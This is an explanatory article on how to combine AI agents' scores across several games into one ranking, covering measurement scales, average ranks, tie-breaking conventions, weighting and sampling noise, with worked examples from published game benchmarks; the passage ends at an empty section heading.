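# Ranking AI agents across several games: average ranks, their pitfalls and the alternatives

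## Why scores from different games cannot simply be averaged

Researchers often test AI agents on games, which require planning, memory and decisions under uncertainty, and which produce a score. An agent here is a model together with the software through which it plays. Skill at one game is weak evidence of general skill, so most game benchmarks (fixed sets of tests with fixed scoring rules) contain several games. Their makers usually want a single ranking of the agents, but they can't simply average the scores, because the games score in different units, such as chess wins, poker chips or floors climbed. A common method is to rank the agents within each game and average the ranks. Other methods rescale the scores first or compare the agents two at a time, and the methods can disagree about which agent is best.

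They all start from a score table, with one row for each of $k$ agents and one column for each of $N$ games. The entry $x_{ij}$ is the score of agent $i$ in game $j$. Luck affects many games, and a language model facing the same position twice may choose different moves, so the entry is usually an average over several runs, a run being one play of one game by one agent. With $R_{ij}$ runs,

$$x_{ij} = \frac{1}{R_{ij}} \sum_{r=1}^{R_{ij}} x_{ijr}.$$

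People bring one question to such a table: which agent is better overall?

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Orak*, published a table of this kind for 15 language models and 12 video games, with 3 to 20 runs per entry. The score in Super Mario is the distance Mario travels before dying. In Stardew Valley, a farming game, it is the profit after 13 in-game days; in Slay the Spire, a card game set in a tower, the number of floors reached; in StarCraft II, a war game, the share of matches won. A model that gets further in Super Mario and earns less in Stardew Valley has gained distance and lost money, and the games supply no exchange rate between the two. (The models are old by now, so the table is good for arithmetic and no guide to which system leads.)

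Averaging each row is the obvious approach, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the arithmetic mean as the default rule in prominent multi-task suites such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, which test language understanding and knowledge. Those suites score mostly in percentages, which makes the problem of averaging different scales harder to see than it is in games.

### How units decide the winner

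*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) reports early results on Atari games, and the raw scores show the effect well. Two of the agents learned to play by trial and error, BASS from the colours on the screen and RAM from the bits in the console's memory. Here are their scores in three of the games, with two averages calculated from them.

| Agent | Asterix | Boxing | H.E.R.O. | Average of raw scores | Average with H.E.R.O. in thousands |
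| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BASS | 860 | 16 | 6,459 | 2,445.0 | 294.2 |
| RAM | 943 | 44 | 3,281 | 1,422.7 | 330.1 |

RAM scores higher than BASS in two of the three games, and nearly three times as high in Boxing, yet BASS has a far higher raw average. The gaps between the two agents are 83 points in Asterix, 28 in Boxing and 3,178 in H.E.R.O., so H.E.R.O. accounts for 97% of the total gap and determines the ranking. If H.E.R.O. scores were counted in thousands of points, RAM would lead, even though neither agent had played differently. The order flips once one unit of H.E.R.O. represents more than about 29 points, because 3,178 divided by 29 is less than RAM's combined lead of 111 points in the other two games.

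The zero point, by contrast, does no harm. A bonus of 300 points for everybody in Boxing would lift both averages by 100.

(These three games are a convenient selection, and no verdict on the two agents. Over the full set of games, Bellemare and colleagues found BASS significantly better in 29 and RAM in 20.)

Economists face the same difficulty when they add up the well-being of several people. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) calls a rule scale independent if multiplying each person's numbers by a separate positive constant doesn't change its results. The sum fails this test, and so does judging only by the worst-off person. If we treat games as the people, averaging scores over games fails for the same reason as the sum.

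Adding raw scores can also give longer levels too much weight within a single game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games that compares an agent's number of actions with a human's, gives the example of a game in which level six takes about 50 actions and level one takes fewer than five. If the actions are added up across levels, taking 10% more actions on level six adds five to the total, which is more than all of level one. The benchmark therefore scores each level separately before combining the scores.

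### What a score can mean

Whether an average makes sense depends partly on what the numbers stand for. The usual classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) sorted scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. Three of his scales matter for games. Each scale in the table below permits everything that the scales above it permit.

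| Scale | What the numbers show | Changes that lose nothing | Summaries it permits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinal | Which score is higher | Any change that keeps the order | Median, percentiles |
| Interval | How large one difference is beside another | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding any constant | Mean, standard deviation |
| Ratio | How many times larger one score is than another | Multiplying by a positive constant | Geometric mean, coefficient of variation |

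Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Length is a ratio scale, so an object twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

Placing a game in this table can be difficult. Distance in Super Mario is a ratio scale if one cares about distance itself, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of skill. If a hard jump a third of the way through is followed by easy ground, an agent that clears the jump gains a lot of distance from one good decision. The Darkest Dungeon score in *Orak* adds up fights won, heroes still alive and the heroes' remaining stress, so it mixes units even within a single game. For scores like these, probably only the order is reliable.

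*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021), a study of how researchers test search engines, gives the criterion behind the table. A statement is meaningful if no permitted change of the numbers alters whether it is true or false. "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. The paper's example of a statement that fails this test compares the mean sweetness of wines from two wineries, with five bottles each. Each bottle is labelled with the upper sugar limit of its sweetness class, which gives 6, 6, 12, 17 and 32 grams per litre at the first winery and 3, 3, 3, 12 and 50 at the second. The first winery has the higher mean, 14.6 against 14.2. If the classes only give an order of sweetness, the numbers can be replaced by their squares, which keep the same order. The second winery then has the higher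 mean, 534.2 against 305.8. The first winery has the higher median with either set of numbers.

From this one might conclude that averaging across games is safe as long as every game has at least an interval scale. It isn't. The proof that means are meaningful on an interval scale assumes that all the values share one scale, so that a change of units multiplies them all by the same constant. In a score table each game has its own. If game $j$ changes its scores by a factor $\alpha_j$ and a shift $\beta_j$, the difference between the averages of agents A and B becomes

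$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\,(x_{Aj} - x_{Bj}).$$

Adding a constant to every agent's score in a game doesn't change the difference between two agents' averages, but multiplying the scores by a constant changes how much that game contributes to it. So if A scores higher in some games and B in others, some choice of units puts A ahead on average and another puts B ahead. This is true even if every game uses a ratio scale.

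The geometric mean, which multiplies the $N$ scores and takes the $N$-th root, avoids this problem because changing the units in one game multiplies every agent's result by the same amount. In the Atari example, RAM leads by about 15% on this measure, whatever the units. But the geometric mean requires positive scores, and games often produce zeros. Ten of the 15 models in *Orak* score 0.0 in at least one game, so their geometric means would all be zero. One of them, o3-mini, has or shares the best score in four of the 12 games. Its zero in Pokémon Red would tie it with Llama-3.2-1B, the model with the worst average rank in the table.

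Statisticians have argued about Stevens's rules ever since. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ordinal data often "leads to fruitful results", and asked only for caution. The statistician Frederic Lord replied that "the numbers don't remember where they come from". Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected that people who use the scale types to choose their statistics ignore both the old criticisms and later developments in data analysis. The choice of scale can matter in practice. When Ferrante and colleagues converted common search-engine measures to interval scales, about a quarter of the decisions about which systems differed significantly changed. The dispute matters less for averages across games, because H.E.R.O. determines the raw average whether or not one accepts Stevens's rules.

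### Differences that a change of units leaves in place

Even if all the games were scored in fair units, they would still differ in how well they distinguish between models. Eight of the 15 models in *Orak* score 0.0 in both Minecraft and StarCraft II. Those models may well differ in ability, but both games are too hard to show it. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-pro, by contrast, won all their StarCraft II matches, so a stronger model could not have done better.

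Luck also affects scores more in some games than in others, but a plain average treats all scores as equally reliable. GPT-5's score for StarCraft II is 25.0 with a spread of 50.0, which is what one win in four matches would produce. A second win would have doubled the score. Its score for Her Story, a detective game, is 74.9 with a spread of only 1.7.

Scores also depend on the opponents and on who moves first. The StarCraft II agents in *Orak* all face the same built-in bots. In Game Arena, a continuing competition on the data-science platform Kaggle, language models play ten games against one another, so a model's results depend on who else has entered. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also lists how much each game favours the first player. In Four in a Row the first player can always force a win, and in Dark Hex, a board game with hidden stones, the first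 player won 61.6% of 2,424 games. Unless agents swap seats, part of the score reflects who moved first.

Finally, a lower score is better in some games, as with the number of actions in a puzzle. Unless those scores are flipped, the average rewards the worst agent in that game. When higher is better, *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of seven AI research tasks, subtracts a baseline score from the agent's score and divides the result by the baseline. When lower is better, it reverses the subtraction.

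### What the remedies throw away

Researchers can rank the agents within each game and average the ranks, as *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) does for image tasks with incompatible metrics. This discards the size of every gap, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. They can instead rescale each game's scores, as *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) does by dividing every score by a reference score for its game. Rescaling removes the game's units and keeps the relative gaps within it, but the choice of reference scores then determines how many floors of a tower are worth one win at chess. A third option is to compare the agents in pairs and count who beats whom, as *When Agents Fail* (2026) does with win rates that count a tie as half a win. This also discards the margins, and fitting a single strength to each agent, as the Bradley–Terry model does, discards any circular pattern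 in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Weights, and what "better overall" means

All of these methods also decide how much each game counts. For scores the general form is a weighted sum, which *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) writes out with weights that are never negative and add up to one:

$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\, x_{ij}.$$

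A plain average gives every game the same weight, $w_j = 1/N$, but a game's influence on the order depends on its weight times the spread of its scores. H.E.R.O. had a nominal weight of one third but accounted for nearly the whole result. Putting all games on a scale from 0 to 100 reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it. The scores in *Orak* are already percentages of each game's maximum, yet the models range from 18.7 to 38.0 in Super Mario and from 0 to 100 in StarCraft II. In a plain average, StarCraft II could therefore separate the models by about five times as much as Super Mario.

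In other formulas, the weights are harder to see. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks in which an agent must make software run faster, combines its speed-up scores with a harmonic mean, so each task adds one divided by its score to the denominator. A task with a score of 1 adds 1, while a task at the floor of 0.001 adds 1,000. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found that the ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator, depending on the submission. Penalising bad failures is defensible, but readers of the ranking are unlikely to guess that ten of the 498 tasks carry most of the weight.

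Ranking agents within each game removes the effect of score spread but still weights every game equally. If two games are nearly the same, the skill they share counts twice. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) observes that designers who set weights typically choose them arbitrarily, and proposes calculating them from a measure of how similar the tasks are. Designers must still choose the similarity measure, but that choice is easier to debate than the weights themselves.

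Game Arena's published results contain 29,932 poker matches and 8,838 chess matches, so simply pooling the matches would count poker more than three times as heavily as chess. Plomecka and colleagues weight each match by one over the number of matches in its game, which gives all ten games the same total weight. They list equal weighting, regardless of overlap between games, as a limitation of their leaderboard.

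*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which concerns a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete, points out that choosing weights means choosing which distribution of problems to average over. Suppose one family has nine similar tasks and another has a single task. The large family counts nine times as much as the small one if every task gets equal weight, but the same if every family does. The evaluator METR uses a compromise that divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so the large family counts three times as much. None of these choices is wrong, but weighting tasks equally measures performance on a task drawn at random, while weighting families equally measures performance on a kind of task drawn at random.

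Two people can read the same score table correctly and name different winners. In an earlier Game Arena snapshot with 23 models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, 247.0 and 243.3. In their direct matches at checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, Opus 5 won 54, lost 13 and drew one. Sol won all eight games of chess, won the poker matches 118 to 82, and won eight bargaining matches, lost two and drew 12. Sol is therefore the better choice for bargaining, and Opus 5 for checkers. Which is better overall depends on what the ranking is for and how much each game should count towards it.

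## Turning scores into ranks, and what to do with ties

An average rank needs no exchange rate between chess wins and floors climbed, because it uses only the order of the agents within each game. The calculation has five steps:

1. Average each agent's runs in each game, which gives the score $x_{ij}$ of agent $i$ in game $j$.
2. Reverse the sign of the scores in any game where lower is better.
3. Within each game, sort the agents from best to worst and number them from 1.
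4. Settle ties by a fixed rule.
5. Average each agent's ranks over the games.

If $\rho_{ij}$ is the rank of agent $i$ in game $j$, its average rank is

$$\bar\rho_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \rho_{ij},$$

and the agent with the lowest average rank leads. In the Atari example, RAM comes first in Asterix and Boxing and second in H.E.R.O., so its average rank is 1.33, against 1.67 for BASS. Counting H.E.R.O. in thousands of points changes neither number.

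Choices made before agents are ranked can change their ranks. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026), a benchmark of data-science agents on four prediction competitions, uses the median of five runs instead of the mean. In a forecasting task scored by error, GLM 4.7 Flash had a median error of 0.108, but the middle half of its runs ranged from 0.070 to 0.222. When results are this lopsided, the mean and the median can give an agent different ranks. *TML-bench* also counts only runs that produced a valid submission and lists the success rate separately. Scoring a crash as zero would rank unreliable agents lower.

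Many games also report both a result and a number of points, and the two can produce different rankings. *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* (Anderson, Rodgers and colleagues, 2019) compared 12 game-playing programs on 28 small video games and ranked them by wins, using points only to break ties. In one game, Lemmings, a program has to clear obstacles to win but loses points for every piece of wall it destroys. The five programs that won any of their 150 runs had the lowest average points, so ranking by points would have put them at the bottom.

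### What ranks keep and what they lose

Ranks depend only on the order of the scores within each game, so an ordinal scale is enough. Any change that preserves this order, such as doubling the scores, adding a constant or taking logarithms of positive scores, leaves the ranks the same, and the change can differ from game to game.

This holds only for changes to the finished scores. Squaring the result of every run before averaging can make two agents swap places, as the two wineries did. Medians over an odd number of runs keep the agents in the same order even then, because each median is the result of the middle run, and an order-preserving change leaves that run in the middle.

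But ranks discard all margins between scores. In one *TML-bench* competition, the best error was 0.0562 and many models came within a few ten-thousandths of it. In another, where higher is better, the best model scored 0.928 and one of the weak ones 0.813. Ranks would space the models equally in both. *TML-bench* uses rescaled scores for its main leaderboard, which keep the relative gaps within each competition, and puts the rank-based versions in an appendix.

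Losing the margins also helps, because it keeps any single game from dominating the result. In raw scores, H.E.R.O. accounted for 97% of the gap between BASS and RAM, but in ranks it can contribute only one place to the gap.

### The Orak table

Park and colleagues chose two popular video games from each of six genres. The models receive a text description of the game, and the fast games pause while a model chooses its move. A score of 100 means, for example, 20,000 points in the game 2048 or a human expert's profit in Stardew Valley. Each model played most games three times and Super Mario 20 times. Here are the average scores, alongside those of three human novices. The last column is the published average rank.

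| Model | Street Fighter | Super Mario | Ace Attorney | Her Story | Pokémon | Darkest Dungeon | Minecraft | Stardew | StarCraft | Slay the Spire | Baba Is You | 2048 | Avg. rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0 | 18.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 31.8 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 0.3 | 11.4 |
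| Qwen-2.5-3B | 20.0 | 23.4 | 20.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 44.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.7 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 0.6 | 10.5 |
| Minitron-4B | 16.7 | 24.4 | 35.7 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Minitron-8B | 23.3 | 31.3 | 29.9 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 63.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 0.7 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.3 | 32.0 | 53.9 | 46.4 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 40.9 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 7.3 |
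| Qwen-2.5-72B | 26.7 | 29.9 | 14.9 | 41.0 | 27.8 | 84.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 20.0 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.7 | 28.8 | 28.4 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 81.3 | 46.0 | 16.1 | 75.0 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 29.7 | 34.1 | 85.3 | 64.2 | 38.9 | 93.4 | 71.0 | 81.4 | 100.0 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 19.5 | 31.6 | 59.1 | 74.9 | 88.9 | 92.9 | 73.0 | 92.3 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 100.0 | 10.2 | 3.6 |
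| o3-mini | 33.3 | 34.9 | 91.7 | 66.5 | 0.0 | 89.0 | 75.0 | 55.1 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 73.3 | 25.3 | 4.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 13.3 | 38.0 | 55.7 | 67.5 | 83.3 | 93.7 | 75.0 | 59.2 | 100.0 | 51.9 | 73.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude-3.7 | 16.7 | 31.7 | 81.9 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 89.9 | 75.0 | 53.6 | 50.0 | 15.0 | 46.7 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0 | 28.7 | 83.3 | 67.2 | 75.0 | 91.7 | 41.7 | 66.1 | 50.0 | 24.9 | 20.0 | 11.5 | 5.1 |
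| Human novices | 20.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 | 72.6 | 86.1 | 90.3 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 33.3 | 52.9 | 100.0 | 22.7 | – |

The software around the models probably favours GPT-4o. All models play a given game with the same software, and Park and colleagues picked the version for each game that worked best for GPT-4o. Other models may do better with a different version. In Street Fighter III, for example, Llama-3.2-3B scores 13.3 with the default version and 30.0 with one that also prompts the model to reflect on its last move before choosing the next. If the other scores stayed the same, the higher score would lift it from a tie for 13th place to third.

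### Four ways to rank a tie

Nine of the 12 games in the table contain at least one tie, so the ranking depends on the rule for ties. Suppose that $b$ agents score higher than a given agent and $t$ others have the same score. Together the tied agents occupy positions $b+1$ to $b+t+1$. There are four common conventions:

- The best shared position gives them all rank $1+b$, as in "joint fifth".
- The midrank is the average of the positions they occupy, $1+b+t/2$.
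- The worst shared position gives them all $1+b+t$.
- Dense ranks number the distinct scores 1, 2, 3 and so on, without leaving gaps after a tie.

The conventions differ most where many agents tie. In Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player pushes words around to change the rules, eight models scored 20.0:

| Score | Models | Best shared | Midrank | Worst shared | Dense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
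| 100.0 | GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 73.3 | o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-pro | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 46.7 | Claude-3.7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 20.0 | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and six others | 5 | 8.5 | 12 | 4 |
| 13.3 | Qwen-2.5-3B, GPT-4o-mini | 13 | 13.5 | 14 | 5 |
| 6.7 | Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 15 | 15 | 6 |

With midranks, the ranks in a game always add up to $k(k+1)/2$, or 120 for 15 models, however many agents tie. Giving tied agents the best position they share lowers the total, and giving them the worst raises it. With dense ranks, a game with many ties counts for less. Last place is 15th in Super Mario but only fifth in StarCraft II, where the 15 models have just five distinct scores.

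Applying each convention to the whole table gives the following average ranks for the top four models:

| Model | Best shared | Midrank | Worst shared | Dense | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 3.33 | 3.54 | 3.75 | 2.92 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 3.50 | 3.54 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.42 | 3.75 | 4.08 | 3.08 | 3.6 |
| o3-mini | 3.50 | 4.04 | 4.58 | 3.33 | 4.0 |

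With the same scores, Gemini-2.5-pro leads if tied agents all get the best position they share, ties with GPT-5 if they get the midrank, and falls behind GPT-5 if they get the worst position. GPT-4o is second or third depending on the convention.

The differences come from how often each model ties. GPT-5 shares its score with another model only in StarCraft II, so its 12 ranks add up to 42 under one extreme convention and 43 under the other. Gemini-2.5-pro ties in four games, and its total goes from 40 to 45. Two of those five places come from Minecraft, where it shares the top score with o3-mini and Claude-3.7. GPT-4o's total goes from 41 to 49, and seven of those eight places come from Baba Is You.

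The eight-way tie at zero in Minecraft affects the lower half of the ranking. Minitron-8B scored zero in five games and GPT-4o-mini in only one. With midranks, GPT-4o-mini is comfortably ahead, with an average rank of 9.21 against 10.13. But if tied models all take the best position they share, all eight models tied in Minecraft come joint eighth there, and similar ties in Pokémon Red, StarCraft II, Stardew Valley and Slay the Spire also help Minitron-8B. It then overtakes GPT-4o-mini, 8.58 to 8.75. This convention is hard to defend because it rewards a model for scoring zero in games where many others do too.

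Ties also affect counts of first places. Park and colleagues report that Gemini-2.5-pro ranks first in five of the 12 games, but it shares first place in two of those. If only outright first places count, GPT-5 leads four to three.

Park and colleagues don't state a rule for ties. Most of the single-game rankings in their appendix use midranks, such as 8.5 for the eight models out of 12 that scored zero in Pokémon Red. However, in one comparison for Street Fighter III, two tied entries both get rank 7, where midranks would give 7.5. The published average ranks are also close to what midranks would give. The 15 averages sum to 119.4, while midranks would give 120, and rounding could shift the sum by up to 0.75. Giving all tied models the best position they share would make the sum 106.8, and giving them the worst would make it 133.2.

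Still, midranks calculated from the published scores don't reproduce the published order. They give 3.5 for GPT-5 instead of 3.6, and 3.75 for GPT-4o instead of 3.6. The largest discrepancy is for DeepSeek-R1, which gets 4.88 instead of 5.1. None of the four conventions, applied consistently to the published scores, gives the published 3.5, 3.6 and 3.6. Rounded scores and a mixture of conventions may each explain part of the mismatch. Small discrepancies matter at the top because, with 12 games, a difference of 0.1 in average rank is little more than one place in one game.

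### Average rank as a win rate and as a vote

On midranks, an average rank is the same thing as a win rate on another scale. Within one game, an agent beats $k-1-b-t$ of its rivals and ties with $t$. With half credit for ties, its win rate is

$$\frac{(k-1-b-t)+t/2}{k-1} = \frac{k-(1+b+t/2)}{k-1} = \frac{k-\rho}{k-1}.$$

Averaging both sides over the games gives

$$\text{mean win rate} = \frac{k-\bar\rho}{k-1}.$$

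Gemini-2.5-pro and GPT-5 have an average rank of 3.54 among 15 models, which corresponds to a mean win rate of 81.8%. GPT-4o has a mean win rate of 80.4%. Average rank and mean win rate always put the models in the same order, so reporting both does not independently confirm the ranking.

Average rank is also equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda described in 1781. Each voter ranks the $k$ candidates, and a candidate gets $k-1$ points for a first place, $k-2$ for a second, and so on down to zero. If the games are the voters, agent $i$ gets $k-\rho_{ij}$ points from game $j$, and its total over the $N$ games is $N(k-\bar\rho_i)$. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* names MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers, as the most notable leaderboard to use the Borda count directly.

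The equivalence depends on half credit for ties, and not everybody defines a win rate that way. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* uses the share of all models, including the model itself, that a model equals or beats. A tie then counts as a full win, and the result is

$$\frac{k-b}{k} = \frac{k+1-(1+b)}{k},$$

which gives the same order as the best shared position. On the *Orak* scores this definition puts Gemini-2.5-pro first and GPT-4o second, while half credit puts Gemini-2.5-pro level with GPT-5. Without ties, the two definitions agree on the order.

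Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, an influential testing framework that went into maintenance mode in June 2026, originally used mean win rate because its tests have different metrics that can't sensibly be averaged. In 2025, one of its leaderboards, HELM Capabilities, switched to mean scores. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* gives two reasons for the change: win rates depend on which models are compared, and small variations in the underlying scores can change them.

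### Unequal points for different places

Average rank gives the gap between first and second place the same weight as the gap between 14th and 15th. The General Video Game AI competition, a contest for programs that must play games they were not designed for, gave the gap at the top more weight by using the Formula 1 points schedule. The first ten places in each game earned 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, and lower places earned none. The agent with the most points over all games won.

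Anderson and colleagues ranked their 12 programs in the same way. BestExpSc came third with 318 points after winning 42.9% of its runs, while the program behind it won 45.5% but had 316 points. Wins decide the places within each game, but the top program in a game earns the same points whether it wins 90% of its runs or 40%.

The schedule also changes the order of the *Orak* models. Tied agents each get the average of the points for the positions they occupy, which is the equivalent of a midrank. Looking up the points for the averaged position doesn't work, because the schedule has no entry for a place such as 8.5. Under this rule, Gemini-2.5-pro has 196.3 points, GPT-5 187.0, o3-mini 172.2 and GPT-4o 163.4.

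Gemini-2.5-pro moves clearly ahead of GPT-5 under the Formula 1 schedule because its worst game counts less against it. It shares 13th place in Street Fighter III, where GPT-5 comes eighth. When ranks are averaged, that game puts it 5.5 places behind GPT-5, enough to cancel several good results elsewhere. Under the Formula 1 schedule, it loses only four points to GPT-5 in that game, less than the difference between a first place and a second. Similarly, o3-mini overtakes GPT-4o because it has two outright and two shared first places and loses very little for its failure in Pokémon Red.

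Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose of the ranking. Someone who wants an agent that never fails badly should prefer equal steps, or even larger steps at the bottom. Someone who wants the best player of particular games may prefer larger steps at the top. Equal steps are also a choice of schedule, although people who average ranks rarely present them that way.

### Where ties come from

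The rule for ties matters because ties are common in game benchmarks, where they arise in several ways. Some games are too hard for many of the agents. In Pokémon Red, the score is the share of 12 milestones that a model reaches, and the first is leaving the player's house. Eight models never left the house, so they tied at zero. According to Park and colleagues, one of them, o3-mini, kept walking downwards because it assumed, probably wrongly, that the exit was there.

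Six small open models all scored zero in Minecraft. Park and colleagues note that five of them produced no code that the game could run, while the sixth, Minitron-8B, sometimes wrote valid code and mined wood but never crafted even the simplest item.

Ties also occur at the top. The Minecraft task has eight items to craft, and o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-pro and Claude-3.7 all made the same six and failed at the same two. More runs would probably not separate them, but a few items of intermediate difficulty might.

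Coarse scores produce ties even when no model has the lowest or highest possible score. In StarCraft II, a model that plays four matches can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, so some of the 15 models have to tie. Baba Is You awards 20 points for removing the rule that makes walls solid, 40 if the model also creates a way to win, and 100 for clearing the level. The eight models that scored 20.0 all removed that rule in every run and got no further. Park and colleagues think many models removed the rule largely by accident.

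Combining the runs differently can create or remove ties. In Baba Is You, Gemini-2.5-pro and o3-mini each average 73.3 because they cleared the level in two of three runs and scored 20 in the other. Their median is 100, the same as GPT-5's. Claude-3.7 cleared the level once, so its median is 20. If we use medians for this game and keep the other 11 unchanged, the midrank tie at the top disappears. Gemini-2.5-pro leads with an average rank of 3.50, and GPT-5's worsens to 3.63.

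Rounding can also create ties. Qwen-2.5-3B and Minitron-4B both score 0.1 in the game 2048, but Park and colleagues rank them 13th and 14th in their appendix, evidently from unrounded scores. Ranks recalculated from a published table may therefore include ties that are not in the original data.

### Ranks without a real difference

The opposite error, false precision, is to treat a difference within run-to-run noise as a full place. Super Mario has no ties in the table, but five models score between 31.3 and 32.0 and take places four to eight. GPT-5 is seventh, with 31.6. Its standard deviation over 20 runs was 10.5, so its average has a standard error of about 2.3. Another half a point, about a fifth of that standard error, would have lifted it to fourth place and improved its average rank to 3.29, well ahead of every other model.

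In the game 2048, GPT-4o, Claude-3.7 and Gemini-2.5-pro rank fourth to sixth, with scores of 5.6, 5.3 and 5.1. Park and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its moves at random, which scored 5.5, and they call the three models' play "almost indistinguishable" from random. The average rank still counts GPT-4o as two places ahead of Gemini-2.5-pro in this game, while o3-mini is only one place ahead of DeepSeek-R1 despite scoring 25.3 against 11.5.

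The problem is worse in games with few runs. Park and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 23.6 ± 54.9 for GPT-4o in Slay the Spire, based on three runs. That interval contains every other model's average score, from zero to 51.9. GPT-4o still ranks fourth, just behind DeepSeek-R1 (24.9) and GPT-5 (26.2).

Park and colleagues also ran significance tests on some pairs of models, which help show how much of a difference in rank reflects reliable differences in score. GPT-4o scores higher than Qwen-2.5-72B in 11 of the 12 games and ties in the other. The tests support a difference in only seven of those 11, including games where neither model's results varied between runs. GPT-4o may well be better in the other four, but for most of them three to five runs are too few to show it.

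### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to state the convention. Midranks are the sensible default, since they keep the total of the ranks constant and match a win rate that counts each tie as half a win. Authors can also report the average rank twice, first giving tied agents the best position they share and then the worst. If the order changes between the two, as it does for the top three in *Orak*, readers should know that the leader's place depends on the convention. Publishing unrounded scores for each run would let others check this.

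A second criterion can break ties. Anderson and colleagues compared wins first, then average points and then the time taken, and gave programs the same points only if they matched on all three. This leaves few ties, but it can rank one program above another because of a trivial difference, such as losing faster, that doesn't obviously make it better.

To avoid false precision, scores within noise of each other should be treated as tied. But doing this in only some games can change which model leads. Tying the five models between 31.3 and 32.0 in Super Mario moves GPT-5 from seventh to a midrank of 6, and it leads the table with 3.46. If only the three models that play 2048 like a random agent are tied instead, Gemini-2.5-pro moves from sixth to fifth and leads with 3.46. Applying both ties makes the two models level again. Researchers should therefore fix the threshold in advance and apply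 it to every game.

Treating agents as tied when their scores are within noise can also create chains. Agent A may be within noise of B, and B within noise of C, while A is clearly better than C. No grouping into ties fits all three comparisons. The midrank formula $1+b+t/2$ can still be used if $b$ is the number of rivals that are clearly better and $t$ the number that are not clearly different. In this example, A gets rank 1.5, B gets 2 and C gets 2.5. With three runs per game, most agents of similar strength will tie under this rule. Some of these ties will hide real differences, because three runs can be too few to detect them.

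A game in which all the agents tie can be dropped. Park and colleagues compared four versions of the surrounding software with both Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-4o, and all eight combinations scored exactly 20.0 in Baba Is You. With midranks, this game adds 4.5 to every total, so removing it cannot change the order. Keeping it makes the evidence look broader than it is. The six smallest models in *Orak* all score zero in Pokémon Red, Minecraft, Stardew Valley and StarCraft II, so a comparison among those six rests on only eight of the 12 games. But dropping a game that separates even a few of the agents can change who leads.

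## What a small number of games does to an average rank

An average rank over 12 games is an average of only 12 numbers. More runs can make each number more precise, but a different set of 12 games would still have produced somewhat different averages and perhaps a different leader.

The effect is easiest to see with two agents. Suppose A would beat B in 60% of all the games that the designers of a benchmark might have picked. They pick five at random, so A gets the better average rank if it wins at least three of them. The probability of that is

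$$\sum_{w=3}^{5}\binom{5}{w}\,0.6^{w}\,0.4^{5-w} = 0.683.$$

The weaker agent therefore leads almost a third of the time. The stronger agent, A, leads 75% of the time with 11 games and 85% with 25. It takes about 65 games for A to lead 95% of the time.

### The noise in a gap between two averages

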